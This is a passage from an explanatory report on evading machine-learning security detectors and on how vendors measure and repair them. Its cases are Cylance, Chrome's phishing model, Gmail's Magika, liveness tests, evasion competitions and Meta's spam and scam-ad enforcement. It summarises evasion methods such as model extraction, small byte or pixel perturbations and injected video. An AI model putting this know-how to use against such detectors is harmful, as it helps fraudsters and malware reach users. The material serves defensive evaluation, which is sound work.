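Finding the attack took more work. According to the *Case Studies Page* of an early catalogue of attacks on machine learning, Skylight's researchers took the product apart to learn what raised and lowered a file's score. They found a second model whose approval could override the main model's decision, and the harmless text exploited this override. Evtimov and colleagues found the same kind of weakness in other systems.

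Skylight published its findings on 18 July without telling Cylance first, according to *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019). Three days later, BlackBerry (2019) confirmed the problem but rejected Skylight's description of it as a universal bypass. BlackBerry said the technique defeated one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The company had already corrected the scoring on its own servers, and it promised an update for the software on customers' computers within days.

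CERT/CC, a US centre that publishes notes on software vulnerabilities, reported that Cylance made three changes to repair the flaw. Cylance added tampering checks to the component that extracts a file's features, strengthened the model to detect when a few features had too much influence on the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC thought the patch should block the text Skylight had used and make similar tricks harder to find. But it regarded the flaw as one case of a broader weakness in machine learning, which it did not expect to be easy to solve.

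Skylight's Adi Ashkenazy said in TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that Cylance would probably have to reduce the model's dependence on text, retrain it and check it thoroughly to remove the underlying bias. Ashkenazy said a traditional antivirus company can respond to a new threat much more quickly by sending out a signature.

In September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) announced that the company had asked SE Labs, an independent testing firm, to examine the latest version. An outside test is better evidence of a repair than a vendor's assurance. But a product can pass a test of one published trick and still be vulnerable to another, which is why CERT/CC distinguished between the particular text and the broader weakness. The episode also does not show whether criminals used the bypass before customers received the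 update.

### Chrome's phishing detector

Google's Chrome browser warns users about phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites. It checks a page's address against a list of known phishing sites and uses a model to score the page's address, text and structure. A newer model examines a small, blurred picture of the page. In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023), Miao, Feng and colleagues tested how easily phishers could fool the newer model.

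Chrome runs its image model for detecting phishing on the user's device, so anyone who has the browser also has the model. Miao and colleagues extracted it, which made a white-box attack possible. They then slightly altered the appearance of 135 real phishing pages that the model had recognised, and all 135 got past it. The calculations took an average of 10.7 minutes per page on an ordinary computer.

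The changes also had to go unnoticed by the people the pages were meant to deceive. In a test with 23 computer science students, participants correctly pointed out an altered area on 34% of the altered pages, but they also reported alterations on 33% of the original pages. This suggests that they could barely tell the difference, even though they were looking for it.

Only 20 of the 135 pages also needed changes to get past the older model. For these, the researchers used a method that three of them had published with other colleagues in 2016, and it still worked. Seven years is a long time for a known weakness to remain in a widely used browser, although the weakness may matter less if other defenses catch the pages.

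The study provides little evidence about those layers. The researchers kept their altered pages on a local server to avoid releasing them, and modified the browser to check local pages. They therefore tested the models but not the list of known addresses, which could have blocked a page as soon as somebody reported it. They also did not measure how many people would have given up a password. In July 2022 Google's phishing detection was showing more than 3.5 million warnings a week, so it was clearly catching many pages that attackers had not disguised well enough.

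The attack may also have been more elaborate than most phishers need. Miao and colleagues infer from the model's output that it checks for imitations of a limited set of popular websites, such as Netflix and Facebook. If so, a phisher who imitates a small regional bank might get past the picture model without altering the page. Real phishing pages are better evidence of the methods criminals choose.

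Miao and colleagues tried two repairs on their own copy of the model. After they retrained it on 50 of the altered pages, it recognised all of the other 85. When they smoothed out small irregularities in the pictures instead, without retraining, it recognised 92 of the 135. Both repairs take little effort, but the researchers tested them on pages designed to fool the original model. An attacker could extract the repaired model and design new pages to fool it. The experiments show that Google could have repaired its model, but the paper doesn't report a response from the company.

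### How Gmail routes attachments

The most complete account of an attack and its repair is *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. A team from Google and Google DeepMind attacked Gmail's malware scanning with the Gmail team's permission, then worked with Google's engineers on a defence.

Running every malware scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive. Gmail therefore searches quickly for known malware, then uses file-type detectors, including Magika, to decide which specialised scanner should examine the file. Adding Magika improved file-type identification, which allowed specialised scanners for malicious documents to examine 11% more files. But if Magika mistakes a PDF for another type of file, Gmail may send it to a scanner that isn't designed to find malware in PDFs. An attacker who causes this mistake can avoid the scanner that is hardest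 to fool.

The researchers first attacked Magika alone. Changing five bytes was enough to fool it on 90% of files, but some of these changes would have stopped the files from working. They then allowed only changes that kept a file usable, testing seven common formats including PDF and Microsoft Word, and needed 13 bytes to reach 90%. Magika examines only 1,536 bytes from each file, so 13 bytes, though a tiny part of most files, is almost 1% of its input.

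The 90% is the success rate against the model, not the share of malware that could get through Gmail. To test the whole system, the researchers sent a malicious PDF to a second account of their own, and Gmail delivered it. They also had to get past Gmail's other file-type checks, and they chose a file that popular antivirus scanners didn't already detect. The file arrived without its usual ".pdf" ending, which might have made some recipients less likely to open it. The test shows that malware could get through Gmail this way, but one delivery isn't enough to estimate how often this would have worked. Gmail's wider spam defences also consider factors the experiment didn't vary, such as the sender.

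### What the published model gave away

Google had released Magika as open-source software, and Gmail was using a version with the same parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone could therefore download the model, calculate an attack in private and expect it to work on Gmail's copy, without sending Gmail thousands of queries that its operators might have noticed.

A vendor can also reveal a lot about a private model through the model's output. The *Case Studies Page* describes an attack on an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint, which put the filter's scores in message headers. Researchers used the scores to build a copy of the model, then used the copy to produce malicious emails that the real filter scored favourably.

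*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* found that retraining Magika and keeping the new parameters secret would help Gmail only against an attacker with limited resources. A ten-byte change prepared on one model fooled another similar model 35% of the time, compared with about 90% when the attacker had the actual model. But an attacker could train many similar models from the public code and look for changes that fooled all of them. As the number of models grew, the success rate approached the rate achieved with the actual model.

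Training the model on adversarial examples had a different drawback, which was lower accuracy on ordinary files. A version trained to resist changes of up to ten bytes identified 97% of ordinary files correctly, down from 99%, and a version trained for 15 bytes fell below 90%. Even the two-point drop is serious for a service that scans billions of emails a day. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training had allowed for still succeeded almost every time.

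The defence Google adopted uses a secret key to scramble the bytes of a file before the model sees them. The model is trained on scrambled files, so it can still recognise their types, but an attacker without the key can't calculate how a change to the file will affect the model's input. The researchers simulated an attacker who knew the method and trained 512 models with other keys. Even after changing 50 bytes, this attacker fooled the defended model only 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Gmail now uses the defence.

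The improvement from 90% with 13 bytes to 20% with 50 bytes reflects both a better defence and the second attacker's lack of access to the model's parameters. The number of bytes is also an imperfect measure of effort because, as the researchers point out, a malware author can change thousands of bytes as long as the program still works. Having to train hundreds of models is probably a greater obstacle, especially for someone who could send an ordinary phishing link instead.

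The researchers claim that if the private version has a defence like theirs, having the public version gives an attacker no advantage. They warn that transfer attacks prepared on unrelated models might still work. An attacker could also succeed by obtaining both the key and the private model, or by sending enough queries to Gmail. Changing a large number of bytes at random can also confuse the defended model.

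A 20% success rate means some attacks still work, but success here means only that a file goes to the wrong scanner, and the attack may still fail at another stage. The researchers said they aimed to make sure Magika was no longer the weakest part of the system, and they report that none of the attacks they described still work against Gmail. They tested a defence they had designed themselves, and most of them worked for the company that uses it. They published the code for the defence but withheld the attack code to avoid helping criminals.

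## Government tests and open competitions

The researchers who attacked Gmail, Chrome and CylancePROTECT each studied a single product, so a buyer can't tell from their success rates whether a rival would have done better. In a test with fixed rules, the tester runs the same attacks against several products and publishes error rates for all of them, including the ones that did badly. The tester also chooses the attacks, so vendors can't limit the test to attacks their products handle well.

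A drawback of fixed rules is that testers cannot learn from each rejection and try something else, as a real attacker would. If they improved the attacks after every failure, later products would face a harder test than earlier ones.

The most detailed public tests of this kind cover remote identity checks. A person who opens a bank account on a phone typically photographs an identity card and takes a selfie. Software then checks the card, compares the two faces, and uses liveness detection (also called presentation attack detection) to decide whether a live person is in front of the camera. Criminals already use faked faces against such checks.

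### Two error rates

Liveness tests report two main figures:

- APCER, the attack presentation classification error rate, is the share of fakes that the system accepts.
- BPCER, the bona fide presentation classification error rate, is the share of genuine users that it rejects.

Neither figure means much without the other, since a system that rejected everybody would have an APCER of 0%. As with the spam filter, a stricter threshold lowers APCER and raises the other figure.

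Passive liveness detection analyzes an ordinary picture or video, while active liveness detection requires the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head.

### The NIST evaluation of 2023

Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, compared 82 passive prototypes from 45 developers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran them on its own computers, using about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 of genuine faces that the developers had never seen. All nine types of attack were publicly documented, so developers could have prepared for them, but NIST didn't announce which ones it would use.

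With each algorithm set to reject 1% of genuine faces, the best missed none of the printed photos and tablet screens. NIST then cropped the same pictures to remove the edges of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it. Error rates rose for every algorithm, although the best still missed only 0.5%. Some algorithms had probably learned to recognise the tablet more than the fake face.

The best algorithm also missed none of the 207 images of silicone masks, but this doesn't show that its true miss rate is zero. Even if the images were independent, an algorithm with a true miss rate of 1.4% would miss none of them about one time in 20.

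Other attacks were much harder to detect. The best algorithms missed 7% of one type and 13% of another. With thresholds strict enough to cut the misses to 1%, even the best algorithms at that setting rejected 7% and 20% of genuine faces. NIST described only the types of attack that several developers could detect well, and kept the rest secret. This prevents criminals from using the results as a list of what still works, but it also leaves buyers unable to tell which attacks to worry about.

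Ngan and colleagues got an encouraging result for defenders by adding together the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms. The combination beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation, evidently because the algorithms didn't all miss the same fakes.

### Homeland Security's first test

The NIST evaluation used stored images instead of live users. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) came closer to real use by bringing volunteers and ordinary smartphones to a test facility in Maryland. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the 2024 test involved 660 people, more than 1,200 attacks and 21 systems, 15 of them passive.

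Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. One system accepted 88% of the fakes made with a screen or a printout, which are among the simplest attacks. The median acceptance rate for those attacks was 2%.

Genuine users had more trouble with the active systems. The median active system accepted 85% of them and the worst accepted only 41%, while the median passive system made no errors. The active systems' error rate was 20% for people aged 46 and over and 9% for younger adults. A bank that chose one of these systems for its security might turn away many of its older customers.

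The passive systems also seldom combined strong security with convenience. Two of them stopped every attack. According to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*, the one made by ID R&D met the 3% limit on BPCER on two Android phones but exceeded it on an iPhone. The other exceeded the limit on all three phones.

### The 2025 test

In 2025, DHS ran a successor, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, and the liveness results came out in March 2026. Paravision (2026), one of the vendors, describes a test with 645 volunteers, three phone models and 18 systems, 12 of them passive. The simplest attacks used printouts and screens, the next level used masks and cut-out photos, and the most demanding attacks required specialised hardware or more money. For each measure, DHS set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal.

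According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, eight of the 12 passive systems met at least the threshold for the rate of rejecting genuine users (BPCER), but only Paravision's met the threshold for the rate of accepting fakes (APCER). It accepted 1.7% of fakes and rejected just under 0.5% of genuine users. Paravision says the next-best passive system had an APCER about eight times as high.

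Three of the six active systems met the limit on accepting fakes (APCER) and two met the limit on rejecting genuine users (BPCER). Only Idemia's met both, accepting 3.3% of fakes and rejecting 4.8% of genuine users. Identy.io's active system accepted no fakes, but Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that it rejected 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit.

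According to Incode, whose passive system came second on this measure, the published APCER is each system's error rate against the type of attack that worked best on it, not an average across types. A system that stopped three types completely but missed 13% of a fourth would get a published APCER of 13%. Incode has an interest in pointing this out, but a worst-case figure is more useful to a buyer than an average, because an attacker who discovers which fake works best can use it every time.

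DHS published the results under aliases and let vendors decide whether to identify themselves. Vendors with good results have more reason to come forward, and they can choose which results to promote. For example, Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports an announcement by the vendor Aware that no attack in the two easier classes had fooled its active system. The article gives no figure for the hardest class.

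Even so, buyers learn more from these results than from a certificate. Many vendors cite a pass from iBeta, a laboratory they pay to test their products. Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* says a product must accept no fakes to pass but can often reject up to 15% of genuine users, and iBeta's public reports confirm only the pass. Paravision's own product made no errors of either kind in iBeta's second-level test, yet accepted 1.7% of one type of fake in the DHS test. Paravision benefits from promoting a test in which it did well, but the two scores show that a perfect result may mean only that the test was too easy to reveal a product's weaknesses.

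### What the rates mean for 100,000 applicants

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications and 1% of them come from attackers with fake faces. There are then 1,000 attackers and 99,000 honest applicants. If each applicant gets one attempt and the rates from the 2025 test apply, the three systems would produce these results:

| System | APCER | BPCER | Attackers let in | Honest people rejected |
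| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | 0.5% | 17 | 495 |
| Idemia (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% | 33 | 4,752 |
| Identy.io (active) | 0% | 6% | 0 | 5,940 |

Honest applicants outnumber attackers by 99 to 1, so even a low rate of false rejections (BPCER) affects many people. About a third of the people Paravision's system rejected would be honest, as would 83% of those Idemia's system rejected. Staff reviewing Idemia's rejections would mostly see honest applicants, and might become too ready to approve the next one.

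Paravision's system does better than Idemia's on both measures, so a bank choosing between those two on error rates alone would pick Paravision's. Identy.io's system would stop 17 more attackers than Paravision's but reject 5,445 more honest people, or about 320 for each extra attacker stopped. If it cost $5 to review each rejection, the bank would spend about $1,600 per extra attacker. That would be worthwhile if a fraudulent account typically cost the bank $10,000, but not if it cost $500. The calculation leaves out customers who give up and go to another bank.

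The DHS test, however, used live volunteers for active systems and previously collected images for passive ones. Volunteers who misunderstood instructions could therefore raise the BPCER of active systems but not of passive ones.

Real applicants may also get more than one attempt. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts against an APCER of 1.7%, the chance of at least one success would be

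1 − 0.983¹⁰ ≈ 16%.

Repeated attempts probably wouldn't be independent, since a system that rejects a mask once is likely to reject it again. But an attacker can switch masks, so limiting attempts may matter as much to a bank as a small difference in APCER.

### Did the products improve?

By a simple count, the systems became worse at stopping fakes. Four of the 21 systems stopped every attack in 2024, but only one of the 18 did in 2025, and no passive system did. Active systems may have become slightly easier for genuine users to pass, since the best one rejected 6% of genuine users in 2024 and two met the 5% limit in 2025.

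These changes are weak evidence about the industry, because the two rounds used different volunteers and systems. The attacks may also have become harder, so a product could have improved and still scored worse. The limits are also difficult to compare, because Biometric Update gives a BPCER limit of 3% for the passive systems in 2024 and 5% for the active ones in 2025.

The aliases make it hard to follow one product over time. "PAD-P9" was ID R&D's system in 2024 and Paravision's in 2025, so a reader who assumed the label referred to the same product would conclude that its APCER had risen from 0% to 1.7%. To measure progress, DHS would have to run old and new versions of the same products against the same attacks. It would also need new attacks each time, to check that vendors hadn't just prepared for the old ones.

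### Poor light and unsupervised selfies

DHS's 2024 evaluation of passive systems used well-lit pictures that volunteers took under staff supervision. Real users may be in a dark bedroom without help. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, measured the difference such conditions make, using pictures of 634 volunteers and nine commercial passive systems. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users.

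In office lighting, with staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine systems kept BPCER below 3% on all three phones tested. When volunteers followed on-screen instructions instead, four systems stayed below 3%. In low light, with staff present again, only one did. In the worst case, a system that rejected no genuine users in office lighting rejected 66% of them in low light on an iPhone 14, but only 4% on a Samsung phone in the same low light.

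The study didn't include any attacks, but Howard and colleagues explain how these errors could affect security. An operator who receives complaints from rejected customers may loosen the threshold, and the system then accepts more fakes in good light as well as bad. The APCER from a supervised test may therefore be lower than the one a bank would see after adjusting the system to suit its customers.

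### Video that never passes through the camera

The most important omission is the injection attack, in which the attacker feeds a digital image or video into the software, bypassing the camera. Ngan and colleagues excluded such attacks from the NIST evaluation, but noted particular concern about personal devices, where a virtual camera may be hard for software to distinguish from a real one. The DHS liveness tests also concerned presentation attacks, which take place in front of the camera. In an injection attack, the attacker doesn't need a convincing mask, and the video need not contain the glare or paper edges that reveal a screen or printout.

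A system that stops every mask and photo could therefore still accept an injected video. Defenders can look for signs of manipulation in the video and check whether it came from a real camera on an unmodified phone. The camera and phone checks are part of the system around the model, and an APCER for masks and printouts doesn't measure how well they work.

In September 2026 DHS announced an extension of its programme. Kimery (2026) reports in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* that the new tests will explicitly target deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents.

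Testing for deepfakes differs from testing for injection. An attacker can play a deepfake on a screen in front of the camera, inject it into the video feed behind the camera, or inject a genuine recording of the victim. A deepfake detector might catch the deepfake either way but miss the recording, which contains nothing fake. Deepfake detectors also tend to have trouble with deepfakes from generators they weren't trained on. General benchmarks for generated media cover this problem in more detail.

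The new document tests cover another way to get past liveness detection. An attacker with a forged identity card bearing their own photograph can take a real selfie, which will pass the liveness check and match the card. Only the document check can stop this attacker. In the 2025 programme, DHS tested seven document checkers and only one met the target for rejecting forgeries, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. A bank that bought the best liveness system but a poor document checker might gain little protection.

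### Competitions in evading detectors

Open competitions reverse the arrangement of these tests by keeping the models fixed while many attackers try to evade them. In the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, first held in 2019, contestants receive malware that a set of models detects, then alter it until the models no longer detect it. The altered programs must behave as before, so that contestants cannot win by breaking them. The organisers added a phishing contest in 2021, in which the altered web pages had to look the same to a visitor. Contestants score points for each model they evade, and the number of queries breaks ties.

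Contestants can change their attacks after every failure, whereas the attacks in a liveness test are fixed. But contestants face only models, not whole systems, and the models don't change in response to the attacks. A competition can therefore show what skilled people can do to a detector, but not how long their methods would have worked against an operator who was watching.

In the 2021 phishing contest that Apruzzese and colleagues discuss, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both teams relied on their expertise. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers, who knew nothing about the subject, needed a median of at least 9,000 queries, though for a different task.

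An attack with a low query count may still have taken a lot of work. Contestants may spend days studying how browsers display a page, or testing ideas on their own models, before they send the first query, and the count doesn't include that work. The winner used about half as many queries as the third-placed team but could have spent twice as many hours.

Suppose an expert needs 320 queries and 40 hours of work at $50 an hour, while an automated search needs 10,000 queries and almost no labour. If each query costs a tenth of a cent, the expert's attack costs about $2,000. The automated attack costs $10, which is 200 times cheaper, even though it uses 31 times as many queries.

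The expert becomes cheaper than the automated search if the operator suspends an account after 100 queries and each new account costs $50. The automated search then needs 100 accounts and costs about $5,000, while the expert needs four and spends about $2,200, including labour. The expert may also be able to reuse the same trick on thousands of pages, spreading the labour cost across them. A defender can't tell from query counts alone which of these attackers to expect, because that depends on the price of accounts and of skilled work.

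## What email providers and social networks report about their own filters

Email providers and social networks have watched both attacks and defences change for about 20 years, whereas evasion competitions keep the models fixed and liveness tests keep the attacks fixed. Some of the companies' engineers have written about what happened. Their accounts are most useful for learning how attackers responded to each defence. They are weaker evidence of overall success, because reported success depends heavily on what each company chooses to count.

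### Gmail and the value of a trusted address

In about 2007, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen described how Google filtered email in *The War Against Spam*. Sender reputation was an important part of the system. Google counted the spam and wanted mail from each source, such as a network address or a domain, using its filter's verdicts and users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". Mail from sources with a very low reputation went straight into the spam category.

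A sender's reputation is harder to change than the wording of a message, but it only works as a signal if senders can't impersonate others. Google therefore adopted SPF and DKIM early, two systems that help a receiving service check whether a message comes from the domain it names.

Spammers responded by opening accounts at well-known free email services, whose messages passed the authentication checks and came from domains that other providers trusted. These services required a CAPTCHA for each new account, but spammers passed the puzzles on to people who were paid to solve them or thought they were unlocking a website. Google then had to stop outgoing spam as well as incoming spam. Taylor and colleagues found outgoing spam harder to stop, because a provider doesn't always learn how its outgoing mail was classified.

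That shift was slow, but in a phishing attack on one bank's customers, the source and content of the messages could change every hour. The filter had to learn from few examples, and many users never reported anything. Suppose 1,000 people receive a new kind of spam and 300 report it. If the provider treats every unreported message as wanted, its training data will contain 700 copies labelled as wanted and 300 as spam, and retraining may teach the filter to let the campaign through. Google used rules of thumb to choose training messages so as to avoid this problem. Wanted mail in the spam folder was even harder to learn from because many people rarely looked there.

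### Making the filter hard to study

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes Gmail's defences as a combination of a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep neural network and some techniques that Google kept secret. One spammer discovered a kind of attachment that Gmail processed but didn't display, and filled it with the names of reputable websites. Spammers also add innocent words such as "meeting" and "agenda" to their messages, but the recipient can usually see those words, whereas the website names were hidden. Hidden words don't improve the sender's reputation, however, so a spammer who fools one detector this way may still be caught by another.

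Google also tried to limit what spammers could learn about its filter, so it did not sort users' spam folders by score. Spammers regularly sent test messages to their own accounts, and the order would have shown them how close each message had come to the inbox. Bursztein advised giving as little feedback as possible and delaying it. This makes the filter harder to study than the one in Lowd and Meek's theory, which answered every query truthfully. It also gives honest users less help in finding the filter's mistakes. A folder sorted by score, for example, would have made wrongly blocked mail easier to find.

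Another defence was to limit how many trial messages anyone could send from one account or network address. Attackers responded by creating fake accounts and hijacking other people's computers. Bursztein considers the widespread use of such limits a major reason for the underground trade in accounts and addresses. The limits therefore made it more expensive for attackers to test filters, but didn't stop them.

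All these defences work best against attacks that resemble earlier ones. Anomaly detection looks for unusual behaviour, and it helped Google in late 2017, when the price of bitcoin passed $10,000. Criminals began using stolen credit cards and hijacked customer accounts to mine cryptocurrency on Google's cloud computers. Google hadn't predicted this, but mining changes a computer's workload so sharply that an existing monitor detected it. The attack became popular because each success earned more than before, not because anyone had found a new weakness in a model. Miners could try to avoid detection by using less computing power, but they would earn less.

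Spammers have also tried to mistrain Gmail's filter with false "not spam" reports. According to a Google white paper on security, 63% of the malicious documents that Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. A list of yesterday's malicious files would presumably miss most of them.

### Interpreting 99.9%

Google has advertised almost the same blocking rate for Gmail for years. In 2019, TechRadar reported that Gmail blocked 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* gave a rate of more than 99.9% in late 2024, as did Google's *Gmail* page in August 2026.

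Van Allen (2015), in *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam*, reported Google's statement that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average Gmail inbox. This older figure differs from the share of spam that the filter blocks. Suppose a user is sent 1,000 wanted messages and 9,000 spam messages. If the filter blocks 99.9% of the spam, nine spam messages get through and make up 0.9% of the inbox. To bring that share down to 0.1%, the filter could let through only one, which means blocking about 99.99%.

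The blocking rate is also hard to reconcile with Google's other numbers. TechRadar reported that new machine-learning filters had begun to block an extra 100 million spam messages a day. According to Dark Reading's *Google Blocks 231B Spam, Phishing Emails in Past 2 Weeks*, Google says it blocks around 15 billion a day, or 99.9% of the total. At that volume, the missed 0.1% is about 15 million messages a day. A filter that already blocked 99.9% couldn't have caught another 100 million a day unless people were sending at least 100 billion. The most likely explanation is that the 99.9% covered only the spam Google could recognise at the time. The extra messages came from categories that had been very hard to detect.

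As with liveness tests, readers also need a false-positive rate to judge the blocking rate, but Google has seldom advertised one. In 2015 it said that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. At exactly 0.05%, someone who gets 40 wanted emails a day would find one in spam about every 50 days. Most people would probably accept that, unless the email was important, such as a job offer.

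User reports come closer to measuring harm. Google said that in the first month of the 2024 holiday season, users reported 35% fewer scams reaching their inboxes than a year earlier. The drop is encouraging, but people don't report a scam while they still believe it, so reports could fall while losses rose if scammers used AI to write more convincing messages.

None of these figures separates AI-written mail from the rest, so they can't show how much AI has changed spam. Google's 2026 figure of nearly 10 million blocked messages a minute is about 14 billion a day, close to the earlier 15 billion. The total shows no sign of a large increase in spam, but it doesn't measure whether individual messages have become more persuasive.

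### Facebook's layers and its search for abusive accounts

Facebook's engineers have long described their work in terms of the attacker's profits. At a meeting of spam specialists, one speaker said that attackers abandon campaigns that don't pay, so the company had made developer accounts scarce, required extra verification and worked on detecting campaigns sooner (Facebook, 2015). The speaker also said that changing the product often works better than building a spam classifier. Meta, Facebook's parent company, was still making such changes in 2026, when it introduced warnings about suspicious friend requests and about scammers' attempts to link their own devices to a victim's WhatsApp account, according to The Record.

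The four-layer spam defence that Apruzzese and colleagues presented in 2023 follows the same reasoning, since its upper layers stop attacks that depend on volume. Every layer mixes machine learning with other techniques, but deep learning is most useful in the last one, which few events reach. Apruzzese and colleagues say that only a small portion of malicious actions gets through, and that this takes huge effort.

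Facebook has also published the measured effect of another system, which looks for abusive accounts, including fake and hijacked ones. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, which is based on the observation that attackers control what their accounts do but not what the accounts' friends do. For example, a spammer can easily send fewer friend requests but can't change how many requests those friends send. The system uses more than 20,000 features of this kind, drawn from an account's connections to other users, groups, devices and network addresses. It was trained first on about 290 million accounts with rough labels, mostly from automatic rules and user reports, and then on 240,000 accounts that people had checked.

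To measure the new system's effect, Facebook had reviewers label 20,000 randomly chosen accounts every day for a month. On average, 3.8% were abusive. Adding back the accounts it had removed gave an estimate of 5.2%, so the system appeared to have cut the number of abusive accounts by 27%. Because the sample was random, it could include accounts that every automatic check had missed.

The 5.2% is still an estimate, because nobody observed what would have happened without the new system. Facebook's other defences might have caught some of the same accounts later, or attackers might have created more. Xu and colleagues explain that an ordinary trial wouldn't give a reliable figure. When Facebook tries a new defence on a small group of users, attackers lose too little to change their methods, so the results look good. After a full launch, attackers have a reason to adapt, and performance declines.

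Attackers had sometimes adapted to Facebook's earlier detectors within hours, but the company had no such reports about this one. During the month measured, at least 97% of the accounts it flagged were abusive, and the share of abusive accounts it caught didn't noticeably fall. A month is a short test, although the system had been running for more than two years. Changing the behaviour of hundreds of real friends is probably impractical for most spammers.

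The same study shows that a company could truthfully report very different detection rates depending on which accounts it included in the test. With the threshold set so that 95% of flagged accounts were abusive, the system caught 98% of abusive accounts in a sample that included accounts other defences had already found. Among accounts that had passed the earlier checks, it caught only 50%.

### Counting fake accounts

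Meta's recent figures show why the number of accounts removed is a poor measure of success. In a report under the EU's disinformation code, Meta (2026) said it had acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, an increase of almost 60%. Over the same period, its estimate of fake accounts rose from about 4% to about 5% of daily active people on Facebook.

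The number of fake accounts Facebook removes depends on how many attackers create as well as on how many Facebook finds. Annual totals reported by PPC Land fell from 6.5 billion in 2019 to 2.6 billion in 2023, rose to 4.3 billion in 2024 and fell to 3.5 billion in 2025. These changes don't show whether detection improved. The totals also exclude blocked attempts to create an account, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. If Facebook got better at blocking fake accounts during sign-up, it would have fewer to remove, and its published total would fall.

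The estimated share of fake accounts is more informative, but Meta has changed how it calculates it. Social Media Today reported that the estimate had long stood at 5% before falling to 3% in the first quarter of 2025 and rising to 4% in the second. Those were percentages of monthly users, but later estimates are based on daily users. Meta's definition of a fake account also includes harmless ones, such as a personal profile for a pet.

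In evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, Meta (2026) said its automated systems had found 99.9% of the 1.1 billion accounts it acted on before any user reported them. This "proactive rate" does not count the accounts Meta missed. Suppose a social network has 2,000 fake accounts. Its software finds and removes 999 of them, and it removes one more after a user reports it. The proactive rate is 99.9%, but half the fake accounts remain. If the company had wrongly dismissed the user's report, the rate would have been 100%.

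Meta's error rates depend just as much on what it counts. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put "enforcement precision" on Facebook at about 91% for the first half of 2026, which implies that about 9% of enforcement actions were mistaken. Both figures can be correct because they are percentages of different totals. If users publish 100,000 posts and Facebook removes 1,000, including 90 by mistake, the error rate is 9% of removals but 0.09% of posts.

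Meta deliberately made its content moderation more lenient in January 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) states that by August the company had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. Social Media Today noted that Meta was also taking less action in several areas, including hateful content. Fewer removals generally lead to fewer wrongful removals, even if the models are no more accurate.

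### Scam advertisements and the cost of being strict

Outsiders rarely learn how companies decide how strict to make their filters. In late 2025, Reuters described such decisions at Meta, based on internal documents. The articles are collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day.

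Meta's software had flagged many of these advertisers as suspicious. But the company banned an advertiser only if its systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or more. To see what this threshold implies, let p be the probability that an advertiser is a scammer, M the cost of leaving a scammer active and F the cost of banning an honest advertiser. Banning is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F.

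If the two sides are equal at p = 0.95, F is 19 times M. An operator who cared only about these two harms would choose this threshold if one wrongful ban were as bad as leaving 19 scammers active. Among 100 advertisers who each had a 90% chance of being scammers, the rule would leave about 90 scammers active to protect about ten honest businesses.

Meta charged suspected scammers who fell below the threshold more to win advertising auctions. As in the theorists' models, a higher cost per attempt should drive out the least profitable scams. Meta also earned more from each suspicious advertisement it still sold. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

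According to another document, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to take actions costing Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest advertisements counted toward the limit. According to a separate document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements that carried a higher legal risk. Even a team that made no mistakes could therefore have removed only about 4% of that revenue before reaching the limit.

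Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate advertisements, but did not provide a corrected figure. He said the documents gave a selective view, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Meta argued in a September 2026 court case that it had never promised the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

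Reuters' account of advertising from China suggests that Meta could have stopped more than it did. In the second half of 2024, a special team used stricter enforcement to cut the share of Meta's Chinese revenue that came from scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team and relaxed some restrictions, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and advertisers may have adapted. Still, the drop and rebound are hard to explain if the only limit was the quality of the models.

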